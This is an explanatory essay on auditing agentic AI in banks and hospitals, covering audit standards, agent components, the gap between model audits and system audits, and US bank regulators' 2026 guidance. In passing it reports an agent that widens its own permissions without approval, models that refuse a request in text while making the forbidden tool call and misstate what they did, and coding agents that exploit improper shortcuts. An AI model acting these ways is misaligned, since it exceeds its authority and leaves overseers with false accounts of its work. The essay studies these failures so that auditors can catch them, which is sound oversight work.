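# Compliance auditing of agentic AI in regulated industries

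## What is a compliance audit, and what makes an AI system agentic?

A compliance audit is an independent check of whether an organisation follows stated rules. The auditor works from evidence and reports to people who will rely on the result. Parliaments depend on such audits to learn whether ministries spend money as the law directs. Banks, hospitals and drug manufacturers face them because the law sets detailed rules for how they handle money, patients and medicines. Firms in these industries have begun to hand some of that work to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them look up records, send messages or make payments.

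### The parts of a compliance audit

*ISSAI 400* (2019), a standard from INTOSAI, the international organisation through which national audit offices set common standards, defines compliance auditing as "the independent assessment of whether a given subject matter is in compliance" with the authorities that apply to it, meaning laws, regulations, policies, contracts and codes of conduct. An audit involves three parties. The responsible party, usually management in a bank, is accountable for what is being audited. The auditor gathers evidence and draws a conclusion. The intended users, such as a board, a regulator or a legislature, rely on that conclusion and must include someone other than the responsible party. A payments department that reviews its own work for its own benefit has not carried out an audit, however thorough the review, because nobody outside the department is an intended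 user.

The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Compliance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2022) uses the example of a tax office. Parliament wants to know whether the office collects value-added tax lawfully. If the office has published a report on its collections, the auditor concludes on whether that report is right. This is an attestation engagement. If the office has published nothing usable, the auditor checks the collections against tax law directly, which is a direct reporting engagement. An audit of an AI agent can take either form. A bank may sign a statement that its agent complied with a rule over some period, or it may leave the auditor to determine compliance from the records.

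The tax collections are the subject matter, and the tax law supplies the criteria, which are the benchmarks the auditor judges them against. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a national edition of the international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. It gives the example of two evaluators measuring customer satisfaction at the same firm. One counts complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, the other counts repeat purchases over the next three months, and they may reach different results. An auditor cannot use "the agent handles disputes promptly" as a criterion until someone specifies the number of days allowed and the event that starts the count.

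Criteria can also conflict. The INTOSAI Development Initiative advises auditors that the law prevails over an internal procedure that contradicts it, and that the procedure can become evidence if following it caused the breach. An AI agent that follows company procedure exactly can therefore be out of compliance in every case it handles.

Much of an audit concerns controls, which are measures, such as spending limits or required approvals, meant to prevent, detect or correct failures. A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its purpose when working as described, and operating effectiveness if it did work as described over a stated period. For example, a sensible spending limit that appears in the policy manual but was never configured in the payment system has design effectiveness but no operating effectiveness.

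ICAEW, a British accountancy body, says an assurance engagement has five elements: three parties, a subject matter that can be examined, usable criteria, enough good-quality evidence, and a written report that gives a conclusion. Some work that firms buy from accountants lacks one or more of these. An adviser who studies an agent and recommends improvements for the client's own use is consulting, not providing assurance. An accountant who runs tests agreed with the client and reports the findings without a conclusion isn't providing assurance either.

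Assurance is the confidence that the auditor's conclusion gives its users, and it comes at two levels. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states an opinion that the subject matter does or does not comply in all material respects, where "material" means serious enough to matter to the users. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to light to suggest non-compliance. Under the standard that the Malaysian Institute of Accountants publishes, an auditor giving limited assurance may rely more on interviews and trends, examine fewer items, use quarterly instead of monthly data, and do little or no testing of controls. Limited assurance can range from just above trivial to just below reasonable, so the report has to summarise the procedures, and users need that summary to judge how much confidence to place in the conclusion. Neither level is absolute,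 because auditors test selectively, most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and controls have limits.

### Four activities that people confuse with an audit

A benchmark evaluation runs an AI system on a fixed set of tasks and reports a score. The score measures what the system can do under test conditions, not whether a particular firm followed a particular rule in a given quarter, and no responsible party has to answer for it. A system can break banking law even if the model it uses scores very well on questions about that law.

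Validation is closer to auditing. It is a technical check, usually done inside the organisation, that a model or system is fit for its intended use. An auditor may use a validation report as evidence and may also examine whether the validators did their work properly, but fitness for use and compliance with the law are separate findings.

In a regulator's examination, an examiner employed by the regulator, rather than the firm's auditor, inspects a supervised firm. Accountants in the United States use the word differently. CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, defines an "examination engagement" as one in which the accountant obtains reasonable assurance. A bank that announces that its agent "passed an examination" could therefore mean an inspection by a regulator or an engagement with an accountant.

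Certification confirms that a product or an organisation's management system meets a published standard. It is evidence of legal compliance only to the extent that the standard overlaps with the law. Researchers who design audit methods also distinguish auditing from certification. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way to grade an auditor's independence, but warns that a good grade does not certify that the system is safe or compliant. If the audit asks the wrong questions, a high grade provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

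### Who checks what inside a firm

Regulated firms do a lot of checking themselves, and many divide it according to the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version in the IIA's *Statements of Position*. The first line is the managers and operational staff who own the risks of their work and operate the controls. The second line is the specialists who monitor and challenge them. The Chartered IIA, the British institute, places compliance, risk management, quality and IT in this line. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and advice but takes no management decisions. It reports to the board so that managers cannot easily suppress its findings.

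An AI agent that does operational work belongs to the first line, as do the filters and limits that the product team builds around it, even where they look like oversight. Compliance and risk staff who set conditions for its use or challenge its results work in the second line. Internal audit checks whether both groups did what they should have. The lines can overlap in practice, and the IIA calls for safeguards where the head of internal audit also takes on second-line duties. External auditors and examiners are outside all three lines.

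### The parts of an agentic system

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, notes that people in the field have not agreed on what an AI agent is, then lists an agent's components. For an auditor, the list is more useful than a definition because each component can fail separately. An agentic system consists of an AI model and the instructions, tools, memory, permissions, guardrails and human approvals through which it acts. Some hypothetical cases show how one part can cause a breach while the rest work as intended.

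The model interprets text and selects the next step. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent receives a letter that specifies a follow-up in six weeks, and the model outputs six months. The booking software records the wrong date, and the patient misses the interval the hospital's protocol requires. Instructions are the natural-language text that sets the agent's role, procedure and limits. If a legal deadline changes and nobody updates the text, a model that follows its instructions will still apply the old deadline to every case.

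Tools let the model use other systems to search a database, write to a file or order a payment. A drug manufacturer's agent might review production records through a search tool that returns only the first hundred results. If the only irregularity is in record 101, the model won't see it and will report none. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions, and it can become outdated. For example, a patient might withdraw consent to data sharing and the clinic might update its register, but the agent may keep sending files to a research partner because its stored note predates the withdrawal.

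Credentials are the accounts, keys and permissions an agent uses to reach other systems. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, describes a hypothetical agent that tunes system performance. The agent needs a backend system to accept more requests, so it temporarily raises its own permissions and finishes the task. Auditors later find a log entry recording the change, but no ticket or human approval. The agent was doing its assigned work, and the fault lay in a permission scheme that let an account widen its own access.

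Orchestration is the software that orders the steps and passes results from one to the next. When several agents work together, it also controls which of them run. IMDA describes chains in which each agent's output feeds the next, supervisors that call on specialist agents, and swarms of agents that work in parallel. The order of steps can matter legally. If the orchestration starts a sanctions check and a payment at the same time, the money may leave before the check returns a match, even though both tools work correctly.

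Guardrails monitor and constrain the agent's behaviour before, during or after an action, for instance by blocking messages that violate a policy. They can cause a breach by blocking too much, as when a filter against medical advice strips a mandatory side-effect warning from a message to a patient. Human approval is the last barrier before a sensitive action, but it can fail if the reviewer doesn't check the request. An agent might correctly flag a prescription as above the permitted dose, and a pharmacist with a long queue might approve it unread. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far, and suggests that firms track how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond.

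IMDA also counts logging among the components. For an auditor, the main product of logging is the trace, the time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, model calls, tool calls, approvals and results for one task. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes auditing, which people do, from auditability, which is a property of the system. A firm can therefore commission an audit of a system that isn't auditable. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible for any violation.

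### Degrees of agency

Two systems with the same components can differ greatly in what they do unsupervised. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what it can reach and change, from its autonomy, which is how much it determines its own steps. An agent that can read any file but change none has a modest action-space, even if it plans its own search.

Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise treat agency as a matter of degree, using four dimensions from earlier research: how loosely people have specified the objective, how directly the system affects the world, how goal-directed it is, and whether it plans over the long term. Their example of a system low on all four is a classifier that scores an application for a human to decide. Their example of a system high on all four is a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no approval in between. They consider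 a conventional model audit, which examines the model's design, data and outputs apart from the system around it, sufficient for the classifier. This seems right only as long as the human really decides. A loan officer who accepts every score has handed the decision to the classifier, even though its code is unchanged.

Most deployments fall between these two. IMDA reports that Bank of Singapore uses agents to read clients' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and to draft a memo on the source of their wealth. The agents run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and human reviewers validate and approve the result. Dayos, an automation company, gives its agent more autonomy over internal IT requests, which the company sorted by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. The agent resolves about 60% of them, such as password resets, without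 an engineer, though a reviewer later audits a cross-section. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The degree of agency thus varies within a single product, so an auditor has to establish it for each task.

### Illustration: the transfer-dispute agent

The transfer-dispute agent is an invented example of an AI system that a bank uses to investigate customers' reports of unauthorised electronic transfers. The agent reads the customer's report, queries the account's transactions and retrieves its notes of earlier contacts. It can then grant up to $1,000 per case in provisional credit, which is money the bank puts back into the account while the investigation continues. It passes harder cases to staff. Below the limit, it acts between human reviews, so no employee has to see the case before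 the credit reaches the account.

| Part | In the transfer-dispute agent (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose language model from an outside vendor |
| Instructions | The bank's dispute procedure, written out as text for the model |
| Tools | A transaction query, a function that posts provisional credit, and a function that opens a case for staff |
| Memory | Notes of the customer's earlier contacts with the bank |
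| Credentials | The agent's own account, with permission to read transactions and post credits but not to make other payments |
| Orchestration | A program that runs the steps in order and carries results between them |
| Guardrails | A check that blocks any credit above $1,000 |
| Human approval | Dispute staff, who decide on credits above the limit and on every case the agent passes to them |
| Logging | A trace for each dispute |

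## Why is auditing the model alone not enough?

A model audit covers the model's design, data and outputs, but the model is only one of the transfer-dispute agent's nine parts. Where outcomes are known, the auditor checks the outputs against them, for example by comparing the defaults a credit-scoring model predicted with the defaults that followed. A general-purpose language model has no single outcome to compare against. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) therefore recommends that auditors examine the training data and test at least four characteristics: performance across many tasks, robustness to unexpected prompts, truthfulness, and resistance to attempts to extract training data. It also warns that a high score on a general truthfulness test doesn't mean the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

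### What a model audit takes for granted

The results of a model audit apply to a firm's own use of the model if three conditions hold. The model must stay fixed, so that the firm runs what the auditor tested. Its inputs and outputs must have a defined form, so that the test cases resemble the real ones. And a person or a separate process must act on the output, so that a wrong answer has no effect until it passes another check. An AI agent can violate all three conditions, whereas a credit score that a loan officer reads and weighs meets them.

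When a model has tools, its output can take effect without a separate step, as when a call to a payment function moves money. Developers mostly test whether models refuse harmful requests in text. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether those refusals extend to tool calls. It gave six leading models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance, pharmaceuticals and law, and asked for things the rules forbid. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings. Even when instructed to verify that each action was authorised, models refused in text but made the forbidden call in 219 runs, all of which an auditor reading only the replies would have passed.

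*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched requests with and without tools on five open-weight models. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call once the model had tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, mainly because it made tool calls for only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe. The models were fairly small, and the tool versions of the prompts named the tools to use, which may have encouraged some of the calls.

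The response of an agent with memory depends on both the current request and what the agent has stored, so two customers who send the same words can get different treatment. An auditor who replays a request without the stored memory is testing a different input from the one the agent originally received.

An agent with delegated credentials can make decisions that used to go through a separate approval process. Two of ISACA's hypothetical cases illustrate resulting problems that the model's test scores don't measure. In one, an agent gives a new AI assistant read access to a knowledge system because the user's task requires it, and nobody approves the access. In the other, an agent that adds computing capacity creates hundreds of software containers, each with its own identity and a connection to internal systems. The containers disappear before the firm's access tools can register them,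 and no record shows who owned them.

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input and may trigger its next action. This breaks the assumptions about inputs and about who acts on the output. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that this fragments decisions, evidence and responsibility, whereas existing governance frameworks assume an identifiable decision point and someone who made the decision.

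A firm can change what an agent does by changing its instructions, without touching the model. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario with neutral instructions, with added safety reminders, and with encouragement to use tools. Across these conditions, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. A bank whose change log lists only model versions would have no record of a change in instructions.

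### From model audits to layered audits

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) addressed part of this problem before agents were common. It proposed an internal audit that runs alongside a product's development and finishes before launch. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In the mapping stage, auditors record who built each part and how the parts fit together, especially where several models feed one product, and begin a list of foreseeable failures to test later. The paper also borrowed the idea of intended use from medical-device regulation. The same algorithm can carry very different risks depending on whether its owner uses it to identify cats or tumours, so an audit of the algorithm alone can't settle how much scrutiny it needs. However, the proposed audit checks products against a company's own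 ethical principles, not the law.

Mökander and colleagues divided auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines the organisation that develops the model. A model audit examines the model before anyone adapts it to a product. An application audit examines the product, including its legal compliance and its effects over time. They placed compliance at the application layer because a general model has too many possible uses to be audited against any one sector's rules. They also considered governance audits of the firms that build on a model, but judged these impractical because those firms are so numerous and scattered. That objection is weaker for banks and hospitals, which already have internal auditors and regulators.

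Later proposals build on these layers or add new ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the division and grade the auditor's independence separately. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) responds to one-time validation in finance by proposing four layers of continuing oversight, which range from software that sits beside each model and enforces limits within milliseconds to modules that independent auditors run. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) addresses a gap in the main governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the standard ISO/IEC 42001, which set objectives but provide no common way to record an agentic system's whole configuration and how it changes. Without such a record, an auditor can't show that the system tested in March is the one that acted in June. These are still proposals, and US bank guidance on model risk leaves out agents.

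### Why sound parts can make an unsound system

An auditor could try to cover the whole system by testing each part in turn. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, identify five assumptions behind that approach that agents strain:

- **Repeatability.** The same test should give the same or an equivalent result, but an agent may take a different path each time.
- **Decomposition.** Evidence about the parts, with some integration tests, should support claims about the whole. Many agent failures arise from the way planning, memory, tools and people interact.
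- **Specification.** Requirements should be explicit, but an instruction such as "escalate appropriately" depends on context.
- **Environment.** Test conditions should stand in for real ones, but outside services, data and human responses keep changing.
- **Timing.** Developers should be able to establish correctness before launch, but behaviour can drift as memory and workflows change.

The list is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it describes a simplified form of testing that good engineers already go beyond. The paper's empirical part surveys 262 papers on validating agentic systems, selected from 4,767 records. Of these, 105 focused mainly on how agents behave on tasks, and only 14 on whether evidence stays valid over time. None of the 47 papers on multi-agent systems contributed an assurance case, a structured argument linking claims to evidence, which would be very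 useful to an auditor. One reviewer did all the screening, and the team did not assess the papers' quality, so the counts show where researchers publish, not which methods work.

### The same model in different scaffolds

A scaffold, or harness, is the prompts and software that turn a model into an agent. Researchers can test how far a result for a model applies to agents built on it by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold.

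Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before acting. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, or by 14 points when runs affected by a software defect are included. The alternating scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a scaffold's structure from the effect of its tools, but this matters little to an auditor because a model audit covers neither.

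*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites larger gaps from public benchmark results, including a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used retail customer-service tasks, which are closer to the work of a bank's dispute desk. Changing one setting lowered GPT-4o's average score from 0.667 to 0.400. Each condition had only 15 tasks, so the difference amounts to four tasks, and random variation between runs was about half as large.

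A model's safety results can also change with the scaffold around it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses from six models, which answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds. A scaffold that split each question into sub-tasks and then merged the answers lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. It often dropped the multiple-choice options before passing on the sub-tasks, so part of the model's work addressed a different question. The other two scaffolds changed the average by less than 2 points. However, the same scaffold could affect models in opposite directions. On the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

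Other experiments found that changing the harness had little effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often coding agents exploit improper shortcuts and reran two models in a shared harness. One model's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and the other's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three harnesses on AI research tasks. The models' ranking was the same in every harness, and their best scores out of three attempts changed by at most 0.035, although the harness did affect how consistent the attempts were. Established coding harnesses probably differ less from one another than the scaffolds in the other experiments do. A bank that builds its own scaffold can't assume that the effect will be as small, and it can't find out from the model's scores.

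### Teams of agents

A firm might expect a team of agents to be safer than a single agent because its members can check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders running on the same model. Each was asked to write software for a hospital that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000.

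The software could not meet both its safety and cost goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to trade for savings. On the three models with the largest gaps, software built by a team of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than software built by a single agent, by 59, 36 and 35 percentage points. Two less capable models showed gaps of about 5 points or less. Agents also built a news recommender that was meant to avoid misinformation. On that task, the model with the 59-point gap had the smallest gap, 3 points, so a team's result on one task does not reliably predict its result on another.

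To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. Agents in teams tended to leave problems outside their assigned modules alone, much as bystanders in a crowd leave it to others to help. The labelling model had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender task, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

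Review is a standard control, but it did not reliably close the gap, whether dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager carried it out. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. An auditor who finds a review step in a multi-agent system should therefore ask for evidence of its operating effectiveness. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product, with authority to change any file. The experiments used only Anthropic's Claude models, on tasks designed to force a trade-off, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to other systems.

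### Reliability over long tasks

Small error rates add up over long tasks, even with a single agent. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent. Then the probability that every step succeeds is *pⁿ*. For twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To complete 99% of such tasks without a failed step, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.95% per step, or one failure in 2,000 instead of one in 100. If the transfer-dispute agent takes twenty steps per case and handles 10,000 cases a year, about 1,800 cases would contain a failed step, even though a test of any single step would show 99% success.

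Steps in a real task are rarely independent. If the agent misreads an account number at the start, every later step may go wrong, so failures cluster in the same cases. If each step still succeeds 99% of the time overall, the share of cases without any failure could range from 80%, if no two failures occur in the same case, to 99%, if all failures occur in the same cases. The 82% figure, which assumes independent steps, is therefore close to the worst case.

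A greater danger is that the 99% figure is wrong. Testers often measure a step with clean inputs, whereas the fifteenth step of a real task receives whatever the first fourteen produced. If the success rate drops to 97% for the last ten steps, the share of cases without a failure falls to about 67%. However, an agent that detects a failed query and repeats it can still finish correctly. Starace found that the two scaffolds with a planning stage recovered from errors more often on the harder tasks.

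Firms may add a second check to catch faults the first one misses, but its value also depends on how independent the two checks are. Ghanem and Al-Bander model this for an auditor and the system under audit, and the same arithmetic applies to two checks inside a system. If each check misses a fault with probability *p*, and the misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When each misses 10% of faults, two independent checks together miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and at a correlation of 1 the second check adds nothing. Two checks that run on the same model are likely to miss some of the same faults.

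### The case for model audits

Auditing the whole system costs more than auditing the model alone. One model audit can serve every firm that uses the model, but each firm has its own instructions, tools and permissions, and any of them can change the result. The number of test runs also grows quickly. Starace planned 6,255 runs to compare three scaffolds, and Cartagena and Teixeira planned 17,496. A small bank can't repeat that many runs whenever it edits its agent's instructions. It can limit the cost by focusing on the agents that could do the most harm and retesting only what a change could affect, but it then has to justify those choices.

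The boundary of the system is also open to dispute. Suppose the bank's transaction database posts a payment late and the transfer-dispute agent rejects a valid claim as a result. The bank could blame the database and call the agent compliant. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that even their three layers overlap and that people can draw the lines in several ways. The audit criteria are the best guide to where the boundary belongs. If the rule concerns how the bank resolves a customer's dispute, the audit should include whatever can change that outcome, whichever department or vendor owns it. The auditor should state the boundary in the report so that users know what the audit left out.

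Some faults originate in the model and are easiest to find there. An audit of one bank's agent is unlikely to reveal that the model memorised personal data during training, and the bank usually can't inspect the training data. If a model auditor finds the fault, the developer can fix it once for every customer. Mökander and colleagues therefore reject the choice between auditing models and auditing applications as a false dichotomy.

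Tests of a model's internals may also help predict how an agent will act. Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and found that weaker activity predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models. The predictions scored between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool.

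### How the two audits fit together

A system auditor can use a model audit as evidence about one component, after checking that the audit covers the model version in use and tasks similar to the firm's. The table shows how model and system auditors might divide the work for some hypothetical faults.

| Fault in the transfer-dispute agent (illustration) | Model audit | System audit |
|---|---|---|
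| The model misreads dates in customers' reports | Can find it if the tests include similar reports | Can find it if the sampled cases include an example |
| The model can reproduce personal data from its training | Better placed to find it | Unlikely to find it |
| The instructions contain an outdated legal deadline | Cannot find it | Can find it by comparing the instructions with the law |
| The credit function posts the same credit twice after a delay | Cannot find it | Can find it by comparing traces with account records |
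| The agent's account has permission to make other payments | Cannot find it | Can find it in the access settings |
| Staff approve large credits without reading the cases | Cannot find it | Can find signs of it in review times and override rates |

The two audits also expire at different times. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank needs new model tests and then new system tests, because the old instructions and limits may work differently with it. When the bank changes the instructions, tools or permissions, the model audit remains valid, but the system audit may not. If the vendor won't allow a model audit, the system auditor can still test how the model behaves in the bank's own setting, but should report the vendor's unverified claims as a limit on the conclusion. A model audit alone gives the bank no basis for stating that its agent complied with the law.

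## What do financial regulators examine when a bank uses AI agents?

US bank regulators have long-standing guidance on models but very little on agents. In April 2026 they replaced their main guidance on model risk and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework for AI. Neither document places new requirements on banks. The rules an auditor can hold a bank's agent to therefore come mostly from laws that apply whether or not the bank uses AI.

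### The guidance on models

The older guidance, SR 11-7, dated from April 2011. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, links it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how far losses would rise together under extreme stress, and too few people inside the banks had challenged them.

Its replacement is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. A program that estimates the probability that a borrower will default is a model. A spreadsheet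 that adds up balances isn't, and neither is rule-based software that uses no such theory, like the check that blocks the transfer-dispute agent's credits above $1,000.

How closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk is higher when a model is complex, relies on many assumptions or uses poor data. Materiality depends on how much of the business relies on the model's output and what the output is used for. A simple model that prices a bank's whole mortgage portfolio may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a complex one that forecasts branch visits. The agencies add that even an accurate model can be high-risk if the bank misuses it.

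Validation has three parts. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they would work roughly as follows:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators assess the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. They might ask why the model leaves out borrowers with short credit histories. Where the theory is hard to evaluate, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.
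- **Outcomes analysis.** Validators compare predicted with actual defaults. If the errors stay outside the limits the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when its products, customers or market conditions change.

Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need forces a bank to start earlier, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until it is validated.

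"Effective challenge" is a principle common to all of this. It means critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. They need the relevant skills, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to be heard. A validator who finds a serious error but has no power to delay the launch hasn't provided effective challenge.

When a bank includes internal audit in model risk management, the auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies. They generally don't repeat the validation. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes that the new guidance is more flexible about this role than SR 11-7 was, and that it puts the quality of a review ahead of strict organisational independence. It is therefore more useful for an auditor to read the validators' findings and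 check whether anyone acted on them than to confirm that the organisation chart separates validators from developers.

### How the guidance leaves out agents

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they "are novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. A bank that uses an agent is therefore still responsible for controlling it, but without the guidance's shared principles. Stanley (2026) also argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks, even though regulators may find it impractical to write definitive guidance at the current speed of progress.

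SR 26-2 can cover only part of a system. Suppose the bank in the running illustration gives its transfer-dispute agent a conventional statistical model that scores each transfer for fraud. The fraud model falls within SR 26-2, but the language model that receives the score and decides whether to credit the customer does not. The bank could validate the fraud model exactly as the agencies describe without ever testing whether the agent uses its scores.

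Parts of the old method would still help with the agent. The bank eventually learns whether some disputed transfers were unauthorised, so it can compare those outcomes with the agent's decisions. That comparison won't show whether the agent told customers what the law requires, or whether it looked at data it had no reason to open. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess because an outside vendor built the language model, and no financial theory connects the wording of an instruction to a payment. Monitoring is the easiest part to apply to the agent, provided the bank watches the agent's actions as well as its final answers.

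SR 26-2 is guidance and contains no enforceable standards. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", which is how examiners tell a bank to correct a weakness. The agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner could not criticise a bank merely because its list of models falls short of the guidance, but the regulator could act if a neglected model led the bank to break lending law.

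SR 26-2 is a poor source of criteria for a compliance auditor, who can't report a departure from it as a breach of law. But if the bank has written the same principles into its own policy, the auditor can use that policy as the criterion and test whether staff followed it.

*Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the OCC's examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a use that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. It presents the revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request gathers public comment but doesn't itself create a rule.

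### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published its framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. The title is the US administration's term for artificial intelligence in general. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers other kinds of AI. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

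The OCC's framework is for examiners. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it and doesn't intend it to create enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should adjust their work to the stakes of each use of AI and to the size and complexity of the bank.

Examiners should also ask how AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, rather than treat it as a separate risk category. For example, the transfer-dispute agent creates an operational problem if it posts the same credit twice, and a compliance problem if it misses a time limit in Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. The bank can send each problem to the department that already handles that kind of failure, but someone still has to notice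 when one faulty agent is causing both.

The OCC suggests that banks classify AI by its possible consequences, how much agency they have given it and how much human oversight it has, more than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. The example also shows a limit of SR 26-2, which classifies systems by technique. A purely rules-based payment agent, however much money it could move, would not meet the April definition of a model because it has no underlying statistical or economic theory.

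The framework has sixteen components in six pillars, and human controls and cybersecurity each appear in two pillars. The questions in the table are examples of what an examiner could ask about the fictional bank agent, and the OCC did not write them.

| Pillar | Components | Possible question about the transfer-dispute agent (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which actions may the agent take, and can its account do anything else? |
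| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to customers if the agent wrongly rejects a week of claims? |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What stops the agent from granting $1,500 as two smaller credits? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who is accountable for the agent, and what do they see each month? |
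| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | If the bank switches the agent off today, who handles tomorrow's disputes? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can the bank show that the credit limit worked throughout the last quarter? |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes how a bank may document an agent before deployment and again after any material change. The document may cover what the agent is and isn't for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. An auditor can compare this document with the agent's actual permissions before reading any traces, and any mismatch is a finding.

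The framework also offers an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank might weigh factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, the agent's autonomy and permissions, the sensitivity of the data, how well anyone can explain the result, and which other systems depend on the agent. The same agent can be low-risk on some factors and high-risk on others. The transfer-dispute agent has narrow permissions, and the bank can reverse a provisional credit. But the agent acts without approval below $1,000, and a customer whose valid claim it rejects may be unable to pay rent. A drafting assistant that runs on the same language model would probably belong in a lower tier.

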